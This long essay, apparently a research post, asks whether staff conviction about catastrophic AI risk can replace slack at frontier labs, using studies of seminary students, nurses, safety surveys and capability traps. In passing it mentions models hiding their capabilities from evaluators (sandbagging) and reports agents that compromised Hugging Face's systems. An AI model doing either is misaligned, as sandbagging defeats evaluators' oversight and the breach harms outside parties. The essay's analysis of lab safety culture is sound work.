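Westrum's opposite case is a B-52 pilot at Fairchild Air Force Base who routinely broke the rules and put his crew in extreme danger. His commanding officers admired him and punished him only lightly, so other pilots began to copy him. His influence ended only with his fatal crash.

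The claim is therefore about leaders, but the argument for conviction needs a claim about staff. The *Benfold*'s crew presumably disliked fuel leaks before Abrashoff took command, and what changed was what their captain encouraged.

People lower in an organization can worry about a danger for a long time without the organization becoming more open. In the early 1980s, Canadian epidemiologists were discussing whether HIV and hepatitis had contaminated the blood supply while haemophiliacs were being told that their blood products were safe. The authorities muted doubts, silenced critics, and kept distributing suspect supplies even after safer, heat-treated ones were available. More than a thousand people died after transfusions. Westrum blames bureaucratic institutions that could not change their ways, so it is not obvious that more worry among the epidemiologists would have helped.

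A supporter can fairly reply that lab leaders share the fear of catastrophe, which makes labs more promising than most companies. But for Westrum, leaders show their preoccupations by what they reward, and staff are good at reading this. An evaluator will learn more about her lab from whether it promotes the colleague who delayed a launch or the one who got it out on time than from any statement its chief executive has signed.

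An evaluator at Google DeepMind may also have to work out what more than one set of leaders cares about. In July 2025 the institute's earlier edition, *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025), recorded that DeepMind's leaders regularly discussed extreme risks in interviews, while the leaders of its parent company, Google, did not. If Google sets DeepMind's budget and deadlines, the preoccupations of Google's leaders may matter more to her than those of DeepMind's leaders.

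DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2023*, a report on software teams, attributes lasting cultural change to simultaneous effort from the top and the bottom. Leaders change the incentives, while engineers adopt better practices and their teams become examples to others. On that view, staff conviction can supply the effort from below, but leaders must still reward the result.

Information can also fail to reach the people who would worry about it. *Irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees* mainly explains how a company can take a risk that all its employees would rather avoid. The post argues that a firm that cares only about its finances loses everything whether it goes bankrupt or the world ends, so it has no financial reason to prefer bankruptcy. It can get around its employees' objections by hiring compliant people, letting dissenters go, or keeping awkward facts inside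 a small group.

Underfunding a worried team may be enough to cause this, without anyone plotting it. The writer offers these mechanisms as possibilities and doesn't claim that they explain what real labs do. But they show that a company's behaviour can't simply be inferred from the beliefs of the people in it.

### 3. Conviction brings unpaid effort and candour

Psychologists use the term safety citizenship for safety work that goes beyond the formal job, such as helping a colleague with a check or speaking up about a danger that is somebody else's responsibility. If shared conviction is enough, convinced staff should make this kind of effort. Hofmann, Morgeson and Gerras studied it in 2003, starting from the idea that employees whose boss trusts and supports them feel they owe something in return, and repay it by doing more than their job requires.

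They found that employees on good terms with their bosses took a broader view of their safety duties, but only where the safety climate was positive. Safety climate is workers' shared sense of how much their workplace values safety in practice. Employees who saw safety citizenship as part of their role also tended to do more of it.

This supports the premise because it shows that people will extend their own duties without extra pay. But the people in the study were repaying a boss, and the study didn't test fear of a catastrophe, which is a different motive.

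The dependence on climate is also a problem for the argument, because it suggests that people return a manager's goodwill in whatever form the workplace values. Suppose the evaluator likes her manager and works in a team that wins praise for punctual launches. She might work unpaid all weekend to finish the scheduled tests for him but keep quiet about the odd result because it would spoil his launch. Her extra work would not make the lab any safer.

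A supporter could answer that a team of convinced people already has a good safety climate. That may well be true inside the safety team, but it is less likely to hold when someone on that team asks the product team for its processors.

Research on candour also points to workplace conditions. In *Safety Climate Dimensions, Leader-Member Exchange, and Organizational Support*, Kath, Marks and Ranney studied how free rail workers felt to raise safety concerns with their supervisors, which earlier research had linked to adverse safety events. They examined safety climate, the worker's relationship with the boss, and support from the organisation as possible predictors. All three describe the conditions around the worker, not how much she fears an accident.

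Even so, staff at frontier labs are much more candid than people in most industries. Hubinger said publicly that his employer wasn't clearly on track to solve the problem he works on. A senior engineer at an aircraft maker who wrote that its planes might kill everyone would probably lose his job.

But it is easier to be candid about a distant danger than about this week's launch. Hubinger's post didn't criticise any particular colleague's work or delay a product. The evaluator has to tell a specific product manager, two days before launch, that his model may have hidden its capabilities. If she refuses to sign off and her colleagues don't join her, the lab can replace her. So they might all sign even if each would be willing to refuse alongside the others.

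Staff can also be candid without a strong belief in catastrophic AI risk. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for twelve frontier model launches and resigned because he thought the companies weren't being careful enough. According to thezvi, he isn't very worried about existential risk. Robinson wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience of making aircraft fly safely or keeping a reactor from melting down. His remedy includes "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", which is close to a definition of slack. Being more afraid wouldn't make up for lacking the training and time to do that kind of planning.

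### 4. Fast organisations can be generative

The best evidence for this premise comes from DORA's surveys of software teams, which use Westrum's typology to score culture. Nearly 3,000 professionals took part in 2023, according to DevClass' *Google-sponsored DevOps survey shows limited benefits of AI, return of elite teams*. The often-quoted figure of more than 36,000, from the web page for DORA's *2023 State of DevOps Report* (2023), is a nine-year total.

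Respondents rated six statements about culture and reported how often they released software, how long a change took to reach users, how many changes caused trouble and how quickly they recovered. They also rated how well their organisation had met its goals over the past year, including profitability, market share and product quality.

DORA found that teams with generative cultures had 30% higher organisational performance than teams without them, as well as substantially better software delivery and substantially less burnout. This counts against the common idea that openness and care must slow people down. Less burnout also supports the argument because a team that wears out more slowly can put in extra effort for longer.

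It is uncertain how much of this is cause and effect. In the full report the researchers write that a generative culture "drives" performance, but in the summary on DORA's download page (2023) they claim only that the two correlate. They also think that practices shape culture as much as the reverse. The same people rated both culture and performance, so a good year at work or a difficult boss may have influenced how someone rated both their team's openness and its results.

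The researchers' choice of measures is a bigger problem for a frontier lab. DORA's *Survey Questions* (2023) covers outages, faulty changes and unhappy users, but not catastrophes. A software team that releases every day has many small failures to learn from and can usually reverse a bad change. A lab has far fewer releases to learn from, and it can't reverse a release that has already helped someone make a weapon.

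With rare disasters, even a good record says little about how careful an organisation is. If *p* is the chance of a catastrophe at each launch, and launches are independent, then

*P*(no catastrophe in *n* launches) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose a careless lab has a 1 in 100 risk of an accident at each launch and a careful lab has a 1 in 1,000 risk. After fifty launches, the careful lab has a 95% chance of a clean record (0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95), and the careless lab has a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). Staff at both labs could honestly report in a survey that everything had gone well, although one lab was ten times as dangerous.

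The argument also leaves out continuous delivery, the practice of keeping software ready for release at any time, which helped the fast teams in DORA's research and went together with generative cultures. DORA measured it by asking people whether a failing test would stop their team from releasing, and whether they put fixing such problems first. An engineer on such a team doesn't need the courage to halt a release, because a failing test already halts it. The evaluator's odd result doesn't halt anything, because the model's score is under the threshold.

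The 2023 report also describes how Google staffed its site reliability engineers, who keep its services running. A new team that had to respond to emergencies needed at least twelve people, six at each of two sites, so that it could cover different time zones without burning anyone out. These engineers had their own chain of management, which protected them from pressure by much larger product teams. Google kept their numbers low relative to its growth, but they still had spare people and independent authority, much as on the aircraft carriers, inside one of the fastest-growing companies in the world.

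Going faster with AI may make the balance harder to keep. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses for the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, which appears to be the latest edition of the research. They concluded that AI magnifies the strengths of good organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, a review of the year's research, adds that AI increases how much teams deliver but often reduces stability. Speed and a generative culture can coexist, as the premise says, but the evidence doesn't show that they coexist without slack or that they prevent disasters.

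### Will convinced people make their own slack?

A supporter could accept most of these objections and still argue that staff can create slack themselves, beyond what managers give them. People who think a model might be dangerous can automate dull tests, skip meetings, teach a friend in another team to run the software, or persuade the product team to give up some processors. If they do enough of this, a lab that looks short of slack from outside may have plenty where it matters.

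Something like this happened at China Lake, the naval laboratory in the California desert that developed the Sidewinder missile. Westrum found that its researchers diverted money from routine projects to more inventive ones, creating their own slack from a budget meant for other things. The laboratory also worked on projects well beyond its official remit, including an early satellite programme, and it repeatedly exceeded expectations.

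The researchers could do this unofficial work only because the routine projects had money to spare and managers gave individuals unusual freedom. Their enthusiasm led them to redirect existing slack, with the backing of the laboratory's management and more senior naval sponsors.

At a lab that has promised every processor to a product or a training run, the evaluator can only take computing power from someone who will notice. To do that, she must already have some authority or ask for permission. Automating her tests would eventually save time, but she would first need several free days to write the software. The only slack she can create without anyone's help comes from working evenings, which she can't do indefinitely.

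Convinced staff could also persuade their leaders to provide slack, which is probably the most realistic version of the claim. Conviction would then be a cause of slack rather than a replacement for it. Timing would also matter. OpenAI paused part of its frontier development in 2026 only after its agents had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### What the argument predicts

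The formulas for substitutes and complements give different predictions for a team with strong conviction but little slack. In the table below, each team scores 8 or 2 out of 10 for conviction and for slack. The weighted sum gives the two equal weight. The numbers are invented to illustrate the pattern.

| Team | Safety work if they are substitutes (weighted sum) | Safety work if they are complements (the smaller score) |
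|---|---|---|
| Convinced, with slack | 8 | 8 |
| Convinced, in a hurry | 5 | 2 |
| Unconvinced, with slack | 5 | 2 |
| Unconvinced, in a hurry | 2 | 2 |

If conviction can substitute for slack, a convinced team in a hurry does as much safety work as a relaxed team that isn't worried. If it only complements slack, the convinced team does no better than a hurried team that isn't worried. The claim that conviction is *enough* goes further than what the middle column shows, because it requires the hurried, convinced team to come close to 8, so that more time would make almost no difference.

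A lab could use its own records to check whether shared conviction is enough. Two anonymous surveys, some months apart, would have to find the belief in every department that affects a launch. Staff would have to keep reporting near misses in the last week before a release, when they are busiest. Their warnings would have to reach other teams the same day, even when no manager rewarded anyone for sending them. The lab would have to postpone some launches because an evaluator was suspicious, before anyone was hurt. Staff would also have to sustain the extra effort, so that the fifth launch in a row was checked as carefully as the first.

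The most useful record for testing this argument would list each odd result, the date someone noticed it, and the date someone explained it. If the argument is right, convinced teams will find the causes of odd results about as often in a busy month as in a quiet one. If conviction needs slack to be useful, convinced teams in a hurry will raise more odd results than other hurried teams but explain no more of them.

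## Studies of committed people under time pressure

Until a lab publishes such a record, the closest evidence comes from committed people in other fields who were short of time. Two psychologists staged an emergency in front of trainee ministers, some of whom were late for an appointment. Two management researchers followed hospital nurses through their shifts, and other teams pooled surveys of workers in places such as steel mills, shops and fishing boats. None of these studies covered people who feared a global catastrophe. But the trainee ministers and nurses had chosen work that centres on helping others, so their behaviour is a fair test of how far people act on good intentions when they are rushed.

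### Seminary students on their way to a talk

In the parable of the Good Samaritan, robbers leave a man half dead by the road. A priest and a Levite (a temple official) walk past him, but a Samaritan, a religious outcast, stops to help. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) suggested that the priest and the Levite may have walked past because they were in more of a hurry than the Samaritan. They tested the idea on students at Princeton Theological Seminary over three days in December 1970.

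Sixty-seven students filled in questionnaires about their religion. The researchers scheduled the 47 they could reach by telephone and later left out seven, four of them because they had become suspicious. The other 40 each read either the parable or a short passage about which jobs suit seminary graduates, then prepared to give a talk on it in the building next door. An assistant told some students that they were late and people were waiting, told others to go right over, and told the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. In an alley on the way, a man sat slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed. As each student passed, he coughed twice and groaned.

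| Hurry | Students | Offered help | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| Medium | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| High | 10 | 1 | 10% |

Indirect help, such as telling the next assistant about the man, counted as helping. Darley and Batson give only the percentages, but no other group sizes fit 40 students and 16 helpers. The middle group is so large because of a mistake in assigning students to conditions. The effect of hurry was statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. But the famous 10% is one student out of ten, and two more helpers would have made it 30%.

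The effect of the parable is much less clear. Of the students about to speak on it, 53% helped, compared with 29% of those about to speak on jobs. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and Darley and Batson concluded that thinking about the Good Samaritan did not increase helping. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald objected in 1975 that their data don't show this, and a blog note, *The Good Samaritan Experiment* (2008), makes the same objection.

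The objection is right. The percentages are 10 of 19 students and 6 of 21. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 6 percentage points less helping in the parable group to 54 points more. Forty students are too few to tell whether the parable did nothing or doubled the rate of helping. So the study is good evidence that hurry reduces helping, but poor evidence that reminding people of their duty is useless.

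Darley and Batson also scored each student's help from 0 to 5. A student scored 0 for not noticing that the man might need help, and 5 for refusing to leave him or insisting on taking him somewhere such as the infirmary. The average scores are relevant to whether a reminder can offset time pressure.

| Topic of the talk | Low hurry | Medium hurry | High hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Good Samaritan | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
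| Jobs for seminary graduates | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.5 |

Students with the parable scored higher at every level of hurry. The parable added about two points for students with time to spare but only half a point for late students, who still scored lower than unhurried students without it. This is roughly the pattern to expect if concern and time are complements. The evidence is only suggestive, because one of these averages comes from three students and the interaction was not statistically significant.

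Reading a parable a few minutes earlier is also a weak stand-in for conviction. The questionnaires are a better one because they measured lasting beliefs. They distinguished students who used religion as a means to other ends, those who valued it as an end in itself, and those who treated it as a search for meaning. None of these outlooks predicted who would stop to help. However, everyone in the study had chosen to train at a seminary, so even the least religious student was probably quite religious. A survey of a lab's safety team would have the same weakness, because it would compare worried people with very worried people.

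Belief did seem to affect *how* the 16 helpers helped. Some wouldn't leave even after the man said he had taken his medicine and only needed to rest. Their plans included taking him for coffee and telling him about the strength to be found in Christ. Students with orthodox beliefs were more likely to persist like this, while those who saw religion as a search tended to give more tentative help. Darley and Batson noticed the pattern only after looking at the data, and there were only 16 helpers. Still, the pattern resembles the behavior of an evaluator who is so sure a model is sandbagging that she keeps looking for it after the evidence has begun to point to a bug.

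The most useful part of the paper for a lab may be its account of why the hurried students didn't stop. In interviews afterwards, almost all of them mentioned the man as someone who might have needed help. Some hadn't thought of the scene as calling for a decision while they were in the alley. Others seemed to have decided not to stop, and arrived looking anxious. Darley and Batson call this "conflict, rather than callousness", since the students were hurrying because an experimenter was depending on them, and stopping to help the man meant letting the experimenter down.

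An evaluator two days before a launch is in much the same position. Her colleagues need her report, and she may like them. If she fears a catastrophe, she has a stronger reason to disappoint them than the students had. She is also less likely to miss the danger entirely, since the lab pays her to look for it. But she might put off investigating a strange result, just as some students didn't work out what they had seen until they had time to think.

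Wills and Van Bavel re-enact the experiment in a teaching video, but they show the 1973 results, so the video adds no independent evidence.

### Nurses who solved the problem and left the cause

Unlike the students, who met one stranger once, nurses deal with small failures all day and have a chance to stop the same failure from happening again. In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) report on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals, and on interviews with twelve nurses. They chose every hospital after the first for its reputation for excellent nursing, so any failure to learn was unlikely to come from poor staff.

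Tucker and Edmondson recorded 194 failures, about one every 75 minutes. Twenty-eight were errors, such as forgetting a patient's medicine for a whole shift. The other 166 were what they call problems, in which something a nurse needed was missing, broken or late, or something was in the way. Most problems were simple, such as missing supplies or a normal meal for a patient with diabetes.

Nurses responded to 93% of the problems with a quick fix that let them carry on, without telling anyone or looking into the cause. The other 7% of responses met Tucker and Edmondson's lenient standard for doing more, which only required a nurse to draw attention to the problem in a way that might start an inquiry.

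The nurses worked hard. Nine of the ten whom the researchers watched for an entire shift stayed late without extra pay, for 45 minutes on average. They cut their lunches short and put off breaks. One nurse who had finished work at 7 p.m. woke at 4 a.m. and called the ward about something she had forgotten to pass on.

One of Tucker and Edmondson's cases shows how that dedication can leave a fault uncorrected. A night nurse on a cancer ward ran out of clean linen that her patients needed at once. She regarded getting it as her responsibility, so she took some from another ward, along with extra sets for her colleagues. Her patients had clean beds within minutes, and she was pleased to have helped them. Seven of the nine nurses who discussed such workarounds described similar satisfaction.

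But whoever supplied the linen never learned that the ward had run out. The other ward now had less, so a nurse there might soon face the same shortage. A manager who looked in would have seen fresh sheets and a capable nurse. If the nurse had cared even more about her patients, she would only have fetched the linen faster, and nothing would have changed to prevent another shortage the next night.

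Tucker and Edmondson blame personal vigilance, efficiency and empowerment, which hospitals usually regard as strengths. Nurses who are taught to be vigilant learn to deal with whatever goes wrong themselves. For the sake of efficiency, hospitals schedule nurses so tightly that they have no spare time to trace a cause. Empowerment often meant in practice that managers had withdrawn from the ward. About nine in ten problems involved a breakdown in passing information or materials to the nurse, often from another department. Nurses had little power over the people who supplied their ward, even though they were free to run it.

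That last finding complicates Hudson's account of the generative stage, in which power passes to the workforce and managers supply what it needs. The hospitals had given their staff power but too little of what they needed. A lab could make the same mistake by telling its evaluators that they are in charge of safety while the product team keeps control of the processors.

Lack of time explains only part of the nurses' behaviour, because drawing attention to a problem can be quick. When an intensive-care nurse left a sleeping child on a specialised bed in another ward, the receiving nurse phoned the intensive-care manager so that it wouldn't happen again. She began by saying that she didn't want to get anyone in trouble. Seventy per cent of the nurses interviewed thought their managers expected them to cope with daily disruptions on their own, and asking for help could look like incompetence.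 One recalled that colleagues had stopped suggesting improvements because nobody seemed to listen, which more spare time alone wouldn't have changed.

The lack of inquiry also cost the hospitals money without their noticing. Nurses lost an average of 33 minutes of each eight-hour shift to preventable failures. Tucker and Edmondson estimate that this wasted $256,000 of nursing time a year in a 200-bed hospital. The 45 unpaid minutes that most nurses worked more than made up for the lost time. Their dedication did replace slack in one sense, since patients received care that the official schedule had no time for. But it also hid the shortage from the people who could have ended it, much as the carrier crew's success in its exercise hid the effects of losing two weeks of training.

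This study provides good evidence of what nurses did, because the researchers watched them instead of asking them. It provides weaker evidence of why, because there was no comparison group of equally dedicated nurses with more time. The researchers therefore can't say how many causes the nurses would have pursued with an extra hour each. A third of the observation also took place at one small hospital, but Edmondson (2004), in *Learning from failure in health care*, concludes that healthcare organisations rarely learn systematically from small failures, which suggests that these nine hospitals were not unusual.

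Someone who thinks conviction can replace slack could reply that the nurses cared about the patient in front of them, while an evaluator who fears a catastrophe cares about hidden flaws and so has every reason to look for causes. That distinction is fair, and it may be the best reason to expect labs to do better than hospitals. But the evaluator's scheduled tests compete for her attention much as the patients did for the nurses'. If she drops the tests to investigate one odd result, a different danger may go unexamined, so finishing them can feel like the responsible choice.

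### What large surveys of workers found

Neither study compares the effects of motivation and working conditions across many workplaces. Researchers do that with meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009) drew on 90 studies in *Workplace Safety*. They defined safety motivation as a person's willingness to make an effort to work safely and the value they place on doing so. They also looked at safety climate and at work pressure, defined as how much the workload interfered with working safely.

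The table gives correlations, which run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. Christian and colleagues corrected them for imprecise measurement. The sample sizes are for safe behaviour.

| Factor | Sample | Correlation with safe behaviour | Correlation with accidents and injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety motivation | 1,393 workers | .57 | No estimate in the main results |
| Safety knowledge | 2,893 workers | .61 | −.11 (not significant) |
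| Safety climate, rated by individuals | 15,327 workers | .49 | −.14 |
| Safety climate, shared by a group | 598 groups | .51 | −.39 |
| Work pressure, rated by individuals | 7,065 workers | −.14 | Weak |
| Work pressure, shared by a group | 182 groups | −.35 | .33 |

These correlations seem to be the best evidence in favour of conviction. Squaring each one gives the share of the differences in safe behaviour that go along with differences in the other measure: about a third for motivation (0.57² ≈ 0.32), but only 2% for the pressure that individual workers reported (0.14² ≈ 0.02). If motivation matters so much more than pressure, a lab might do better to hire people who are worried about catastrophic AI risk than to relax its deadlines.

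The comparison is less favourable to motivation than it looks. People who say they are willing to make an effort for safety will probably also say they are making it. Christian and colleagues found that 92% of the measures of individuals' behaviour and accidents came from the workers themselves, whereas 64% of the measures for groups came from records or outside observers. The group figures are therefore more trustworthy, and work pressure matters a good deal more in them, although the estimate for safe behaviour comes from only three samples.

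The motivation figure also combines different kinds of behaviour. Christian and colleagues separated compliance, which means following safety rules, from participation, the voluntary work that includes safety citizenship. Participation is much closer to a generative culture. They expected motivation to matter most for participation but had enough data only for compliance, where the correlation was .44. They therefore couldn't test whether willing people do more than their job requires, a claim on which much of the case for conviction depends. They did have participation data for safety climate, and the correlation was .59.

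*Safety at Work* (Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann, 2011) combined 203 samples totaling 186,440 workers. It divided working conditions into job demands, such as hazards and complex tasks, and job resources, such as knowledge, autonomy and support. The most important demand varied by industry, but a supportive environment was the resource that best explained differences in burnout, engagement and safety in every industry studied. This fits the nurses' experience, since they lacked both time and a manager who wanted to hear from them.

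Speaking up follows a similar pattern. *See something, say something*, a meta-analysis of how workers raise safety concerns, found that they do so more often where leaders and colleagues support safety. It also found that speaking up helped explain who followed safety rules, even after accounting for knowledge and motivation. A lab that measured only how much its staff cared would miss these effects.

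### What a correlation cannot settle

Most of these studies measured everything at one time, so they can't establish what causes what. Motivation may lead people to work safely, but an accident may also cause workers to lose faith in their managers and stop trying. Or a good manager may both inspire her staff and protect them from impossible schedules, in which case some of the safety attributed to motivation would be due to having enough time.

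There is a further difficulty that even perfect data on cause wouldn't remove. A correlation between motivation and safety doesn't show whether motivation can *replace* anything. The four invented teams in the previous section make this easy to check. If conviction and slack are perfect complements, the teams' safety work scores 8, 2, 2 and 2, and the correlation between conviction and safety work is

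*r* = 18 / √(36 × 27) ≈ 0.58

That is almost exactly the 0.57 that Christian and colleagues found for motivation. The match is a coincidence, but it shows that conviction could correlate strongly with safety even if it couldn't make up for any lost slack. If the two were perfect substitutes, the correlation would be about 0.71, which is too close for a survey to tell the two cases apart.

To do that, researchers would have to test whether pressure does less harm to people who care more. In *Behaving safely under pressure*, Bronkhorst (2015) ran a similar test on more than 6,000 Dutch healthcare workers, but with safety climate in place of personal conviction. Work pressure was directly associated with how safely people behaved, and a good climate "somewhat" reduced the harm. If conviction works the same way, it would reduce the damage from hurry in a lab but not eliminate it, which falls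 between the two formulas. This result may not carry over to conviction, because safety climate is what workers believe about their employer, and an evaluator who is frightened of AI risk may think very poorly of hers.

### From the alley and the ward to a lab

Deadlines, dedication and dependence on other departments carry over to a lab fairly well. The main differences are in what people fear, how much power they have, and how much they control their own work.

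Nurses and factory workers deal with hazards they can see, and some learn from injuries to people they know. An evaluator fears a catastrophe that has never happened, so caution learned from experience will be weaker in her case and she has to rely more on conviction. On the other hand, nurses saw failures so often that working around them became routine. A strange result that turns up twice a year might get more attention than the tenth missing item of the week, if staff recognise it as strange.

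A related weakness of the surveys is that much of the safe behaviour they count is wearing protective equipment, following procedures and reporting hazards, and the accidents are mostly injuries to the workers themselves. An evaluator who delays a launch, by contrast, is protecting strangers from harm that will probably not happen this time. The correlations might be higher or lower for that kind of decision.

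Leading AI researchers have more bargaining power than most of the people in these studies because they can find other well-paid jobs and journalists listen when they complain. Nurses have relatively low status in a hospital, but Tucker and Edmondson also describe them as expensive and in short supply, and hospitals responded by using every minute of their time. Being hard to replace gives staff power only if they use it to ask for something, and an evaluator who works all weekend to meet the deadline is helping the launch instead.

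Control over one's work seems the difference most likely to favour labs. A nurse can't leave a patient for two hours to reorganise the linen supply, while an evaluator may be able to change the order of her tests or write a program that runs them overnight. But the students' behaviour is a reason not to expect too much from this. They were free to stop and help, and a practice talk could easily have waited five minutes, yet nine out of ten of those who were late gave no help. They didn't treat the deadline as something they could break. On the aircraft carriers, the navy dealt with this by telling sailors in advance that they could, and must, halt operations on the deck.

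These findings change some of the ratings in the table of generative behaviours. Darley and Batson's experiment is relevant to acting before harm, and to some extent to seeking bad news, because hurried people may put off thinking about what they have seen. It supports the high rating for time in both rows. Tucker and Edmondson's study is relevant to inquiring into causes, reporting near misses and sharing information across teams. Reporting is rated in the table as needing little slack, but the nurses seldom made even a telephone call, which takes little time. Reporting seems to need more authority than the table indicates, or at least some confidence that a person with authority will act. None of these studies covers people who raised the alarm and were overruled, as engineers were before the Challenger launch.

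These studies also don't test whether people stay uneasy when things are going well, which is the behaviour that fear should help most. The students had no run of successes to make them complacent, and the nurses faced too many daily failures to become complacent. A study of that behaviour would need a team that expects a disaster and has gone years without one, which roughly describes the safety staff at a frontier lab.

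## How shortage of time feeds on itself

The studies of seminary students and nurses couldn't show what happens to a team that stays short of time for a year. Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, management researchers at MIT, spent a decade studying companies in that position, including makers of cars, chemicals and semiconductors. They found a pattern they call the capability trap, in which hurried people skip work that would have saved them time later and so become even more hurried.

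*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) starts from two ways to close the gap between what a team produces and what its managers want. People can work harder, which raises output immediately. A working week that is 20% longer might add 20% to output, but only until people go back to normal hours. They can also improve how they work, by servicing machines, training, or tracing a fault to its cause. Improvement takes longer to raise output, perhaps a few months for a simple machine and several years for something as complex as product design, and some attempts fail. A successful improvement makes every later hour of work more productive.

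Capability is their term for how much useful work a team gets out of an hour. It declines without maintenance, because machines age and procedures go out of date. A team under pressure first shortens its breaks and stays late, often without pay if it does office or research work. Once it can't work any more hours, it cuts the time it spends on maintenance.

When a team skips upkeep, nothing bad happens for a while. A software engineer who doesn't write down how her program works finishes sooner, but when she has to fix it weeks or months later, the fix takes longer. By then the team is slower and further behind, so it cuts upkeep again.

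Upkeep disrupts work less when an organisation has slack. Repenning and Sterman (2002), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, point out that a factory loses little production by trying out a repair on a machine that would otherwise stand idle. If every machine is busy, the same repair stops production. The organisations with the least slack therefore have the strongest reason to put off upkeep.

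### A year without upkeep

The model rests on a simple product:

*Q* = *W* × *C*

where *Q* is output, *W* is the hours spent on the work itself and *C* is capability. In an invented example, a team has 40 hours a week and spends 8 of them on upkeep, which is just enough to keep capability at 1. Its output is 32 × 1 = 32. Then it drops upkeep altogether, and capability falls by 5% a month:

*C* after *t* months = 0.95ᵗ

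The table compares this team with one that carries on as before, and with two teams that work 50 hours a week.

| Months after the cut | 40 hours, 8 on upkeep | 40 hours, no upkeep | 50 hours, no upkeep | 50 hours, 8 on upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 42 |
| 4 | 32 | 32.6 | 40.7 | 42 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.0 | 38.7 | 42 |
| 9 | 32 | 25.2 | 31.5 | 42 |
| 12 | 32 | 21.6 | 27.0 | 42 |

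When the 40-hour team cuts upkeep, its output jumps from 32 to 40, then drops below 32 after five months. By then it has gained about 84 hours' worth of extra work, assuming four weeks to the month. It loses nearly all of that over the next five months, so after about ten months its total output is about what it would have been without the cut, but its capability has fallen to 0.6.

Reversing the decline lowers output further at first. Suppose the team changes its mind after five months and spends 16 hours a week on upkeep, which restores capability by 5% a month. Output falls at once from 31 to 24 × 0.774 ≈ 18.6, and capability takes six months to return to 1, so a manager who judged the new policy by its first month would cancel it.

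The two 50-hour teams are equally committed, since both work ten extra hours a week. The team that spends all its time on scheduled work takes nine months to fall below an output of 32, four months longer than the 40-hour team. The team that keeps 8 hours for upkeep produces less at first but is ahead by the fourth month, and its output stays at 42 for as long as people can sustain the longer week. The effect of conviction therefore depends on how the team uses the extra hours and how long people can keep working them.

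Even the better team is at risk if its managers get used to 42 and plan the next launches around it. When people tire and return to 40 hours, they can't reach 42 even if they stop all upkeep. Repenning and Sterman often saw companies respond to early gains by raising targets or cutting staff, which took away the time that had produced the gains.

### Two programmes under one boss

The model grew out of two programmes in a division of a US carmaker that designed and made electronic components. Repenning and Sterman based their 2002 account on 64 interviews with 56 people, along with company records and observation. Between 1988 and 1995, the first programme cut the time a product spent in the factory from about fifteen days to less than one. This freed so much floor space that the division no longer needed two of the five new plants it had planned.

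The executive behind that success then tried to speed up product design. He wanted 50% more throughput in two years, and he expected engineers to learn new software, plan their projects in more detail and file finished designs in a shared library for others to reuse. The engineers mostly thought this was a good way to work but didn't have time for it. One interviewee explained the priorities: "The only thing they shoot you for around here is missing product launch." None of those interviewed believed that the new process had materially changed their job.

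Because the same man led both programmes, leadership alone can't explain the difference. Repenning and Sterman attribute it mainly to delay. Products never took more than a month to get through the factory, so the first improvements produced results quickly and gave people time to make more. Design projects took over three years, so nobody could point to a benefit while the pressure was at its worst.

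Senior managers thought instead that the engineers lacked discipline. Repenning and Sterman show how a manager can see evidence for this every week even when it is wrong. Suppose a manager pressures a team because it needs six more hours of output per person. People find two hours by cutting breaks and web-surfing, and take the other four from training and upkeep, but the manager doesn't see that second cut. He concludes that each person had six idle hours, three times the true number. When capability drops months later, he thinks they are slacking again.

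The carmaker's staff made the mistake easier by hiding their shortcuts. Engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because people kept quiet about known defects, hoping someone else's would come out first. Shortage of time had therefore damaged the reporting of problems as well as the work.

A frontier lab could make the same error in a form that flatters its staff. Its managers are unlikely to think that people who fear a catastrophe are lazy. But if a worried team meets a deadline that seemed impossible, partly by skipping upkeep, they may credit the whole result to its dedication, and the team may agree. Everyone would then go into the next launch with more faith in conviction, even though the skipped upkeep had left them less capable.

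The evidence for the model is detailed but narrow in scope. Repenning and Sterman acknowledge that they studied two programmes in one company and relied partly on people's memories. Morrison (2007) notes in *Insights from Modeling the Dynamics of Process Improvement* that they also did not build a simulation in their 2002 study. The conference abstract *The Capability Trap* extends the idea to a fatal bridge collapse in Minneapolis and to American health care, where the nurses' workarounds seem to be an example.

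### Getting worse before getting better

Two companies in the chemical and oil industries did escape this cycle. In 1991 Du Pont found that, relative to the value of its plants, it was spending 10–30% more on maintenance than the best firms in its industry, yet its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. Mechanics were too busy repairing breakdowns to do the servicing that would have prevented them. A team led by Du Pont manager Winston Ledet turned the model into a game in which staff ran a plant for a few hours and saw the delayed effects of their decisions. At plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%, while at 23 comparable plants they rose by 7%. Keener managers may have signed up first, in which case the difference overstates the programme's effect.

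BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, is the more interesting case because its staff had something to fear. The refinery started using the game in 1994, and within six months its maintenance costs had risen by 30%. Managers accepted this because they had seen the same thing happen in the game. In 1996 BP announced that it would sell the refinery, then that it would close it. Some people left. According to Ledet, who by then was working with companies that used his game, those who stayed did so by choice and took responsibility for giving the refinery a future. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58, safety incidents fell by three quarters, and another company bought the refinery in 1998.

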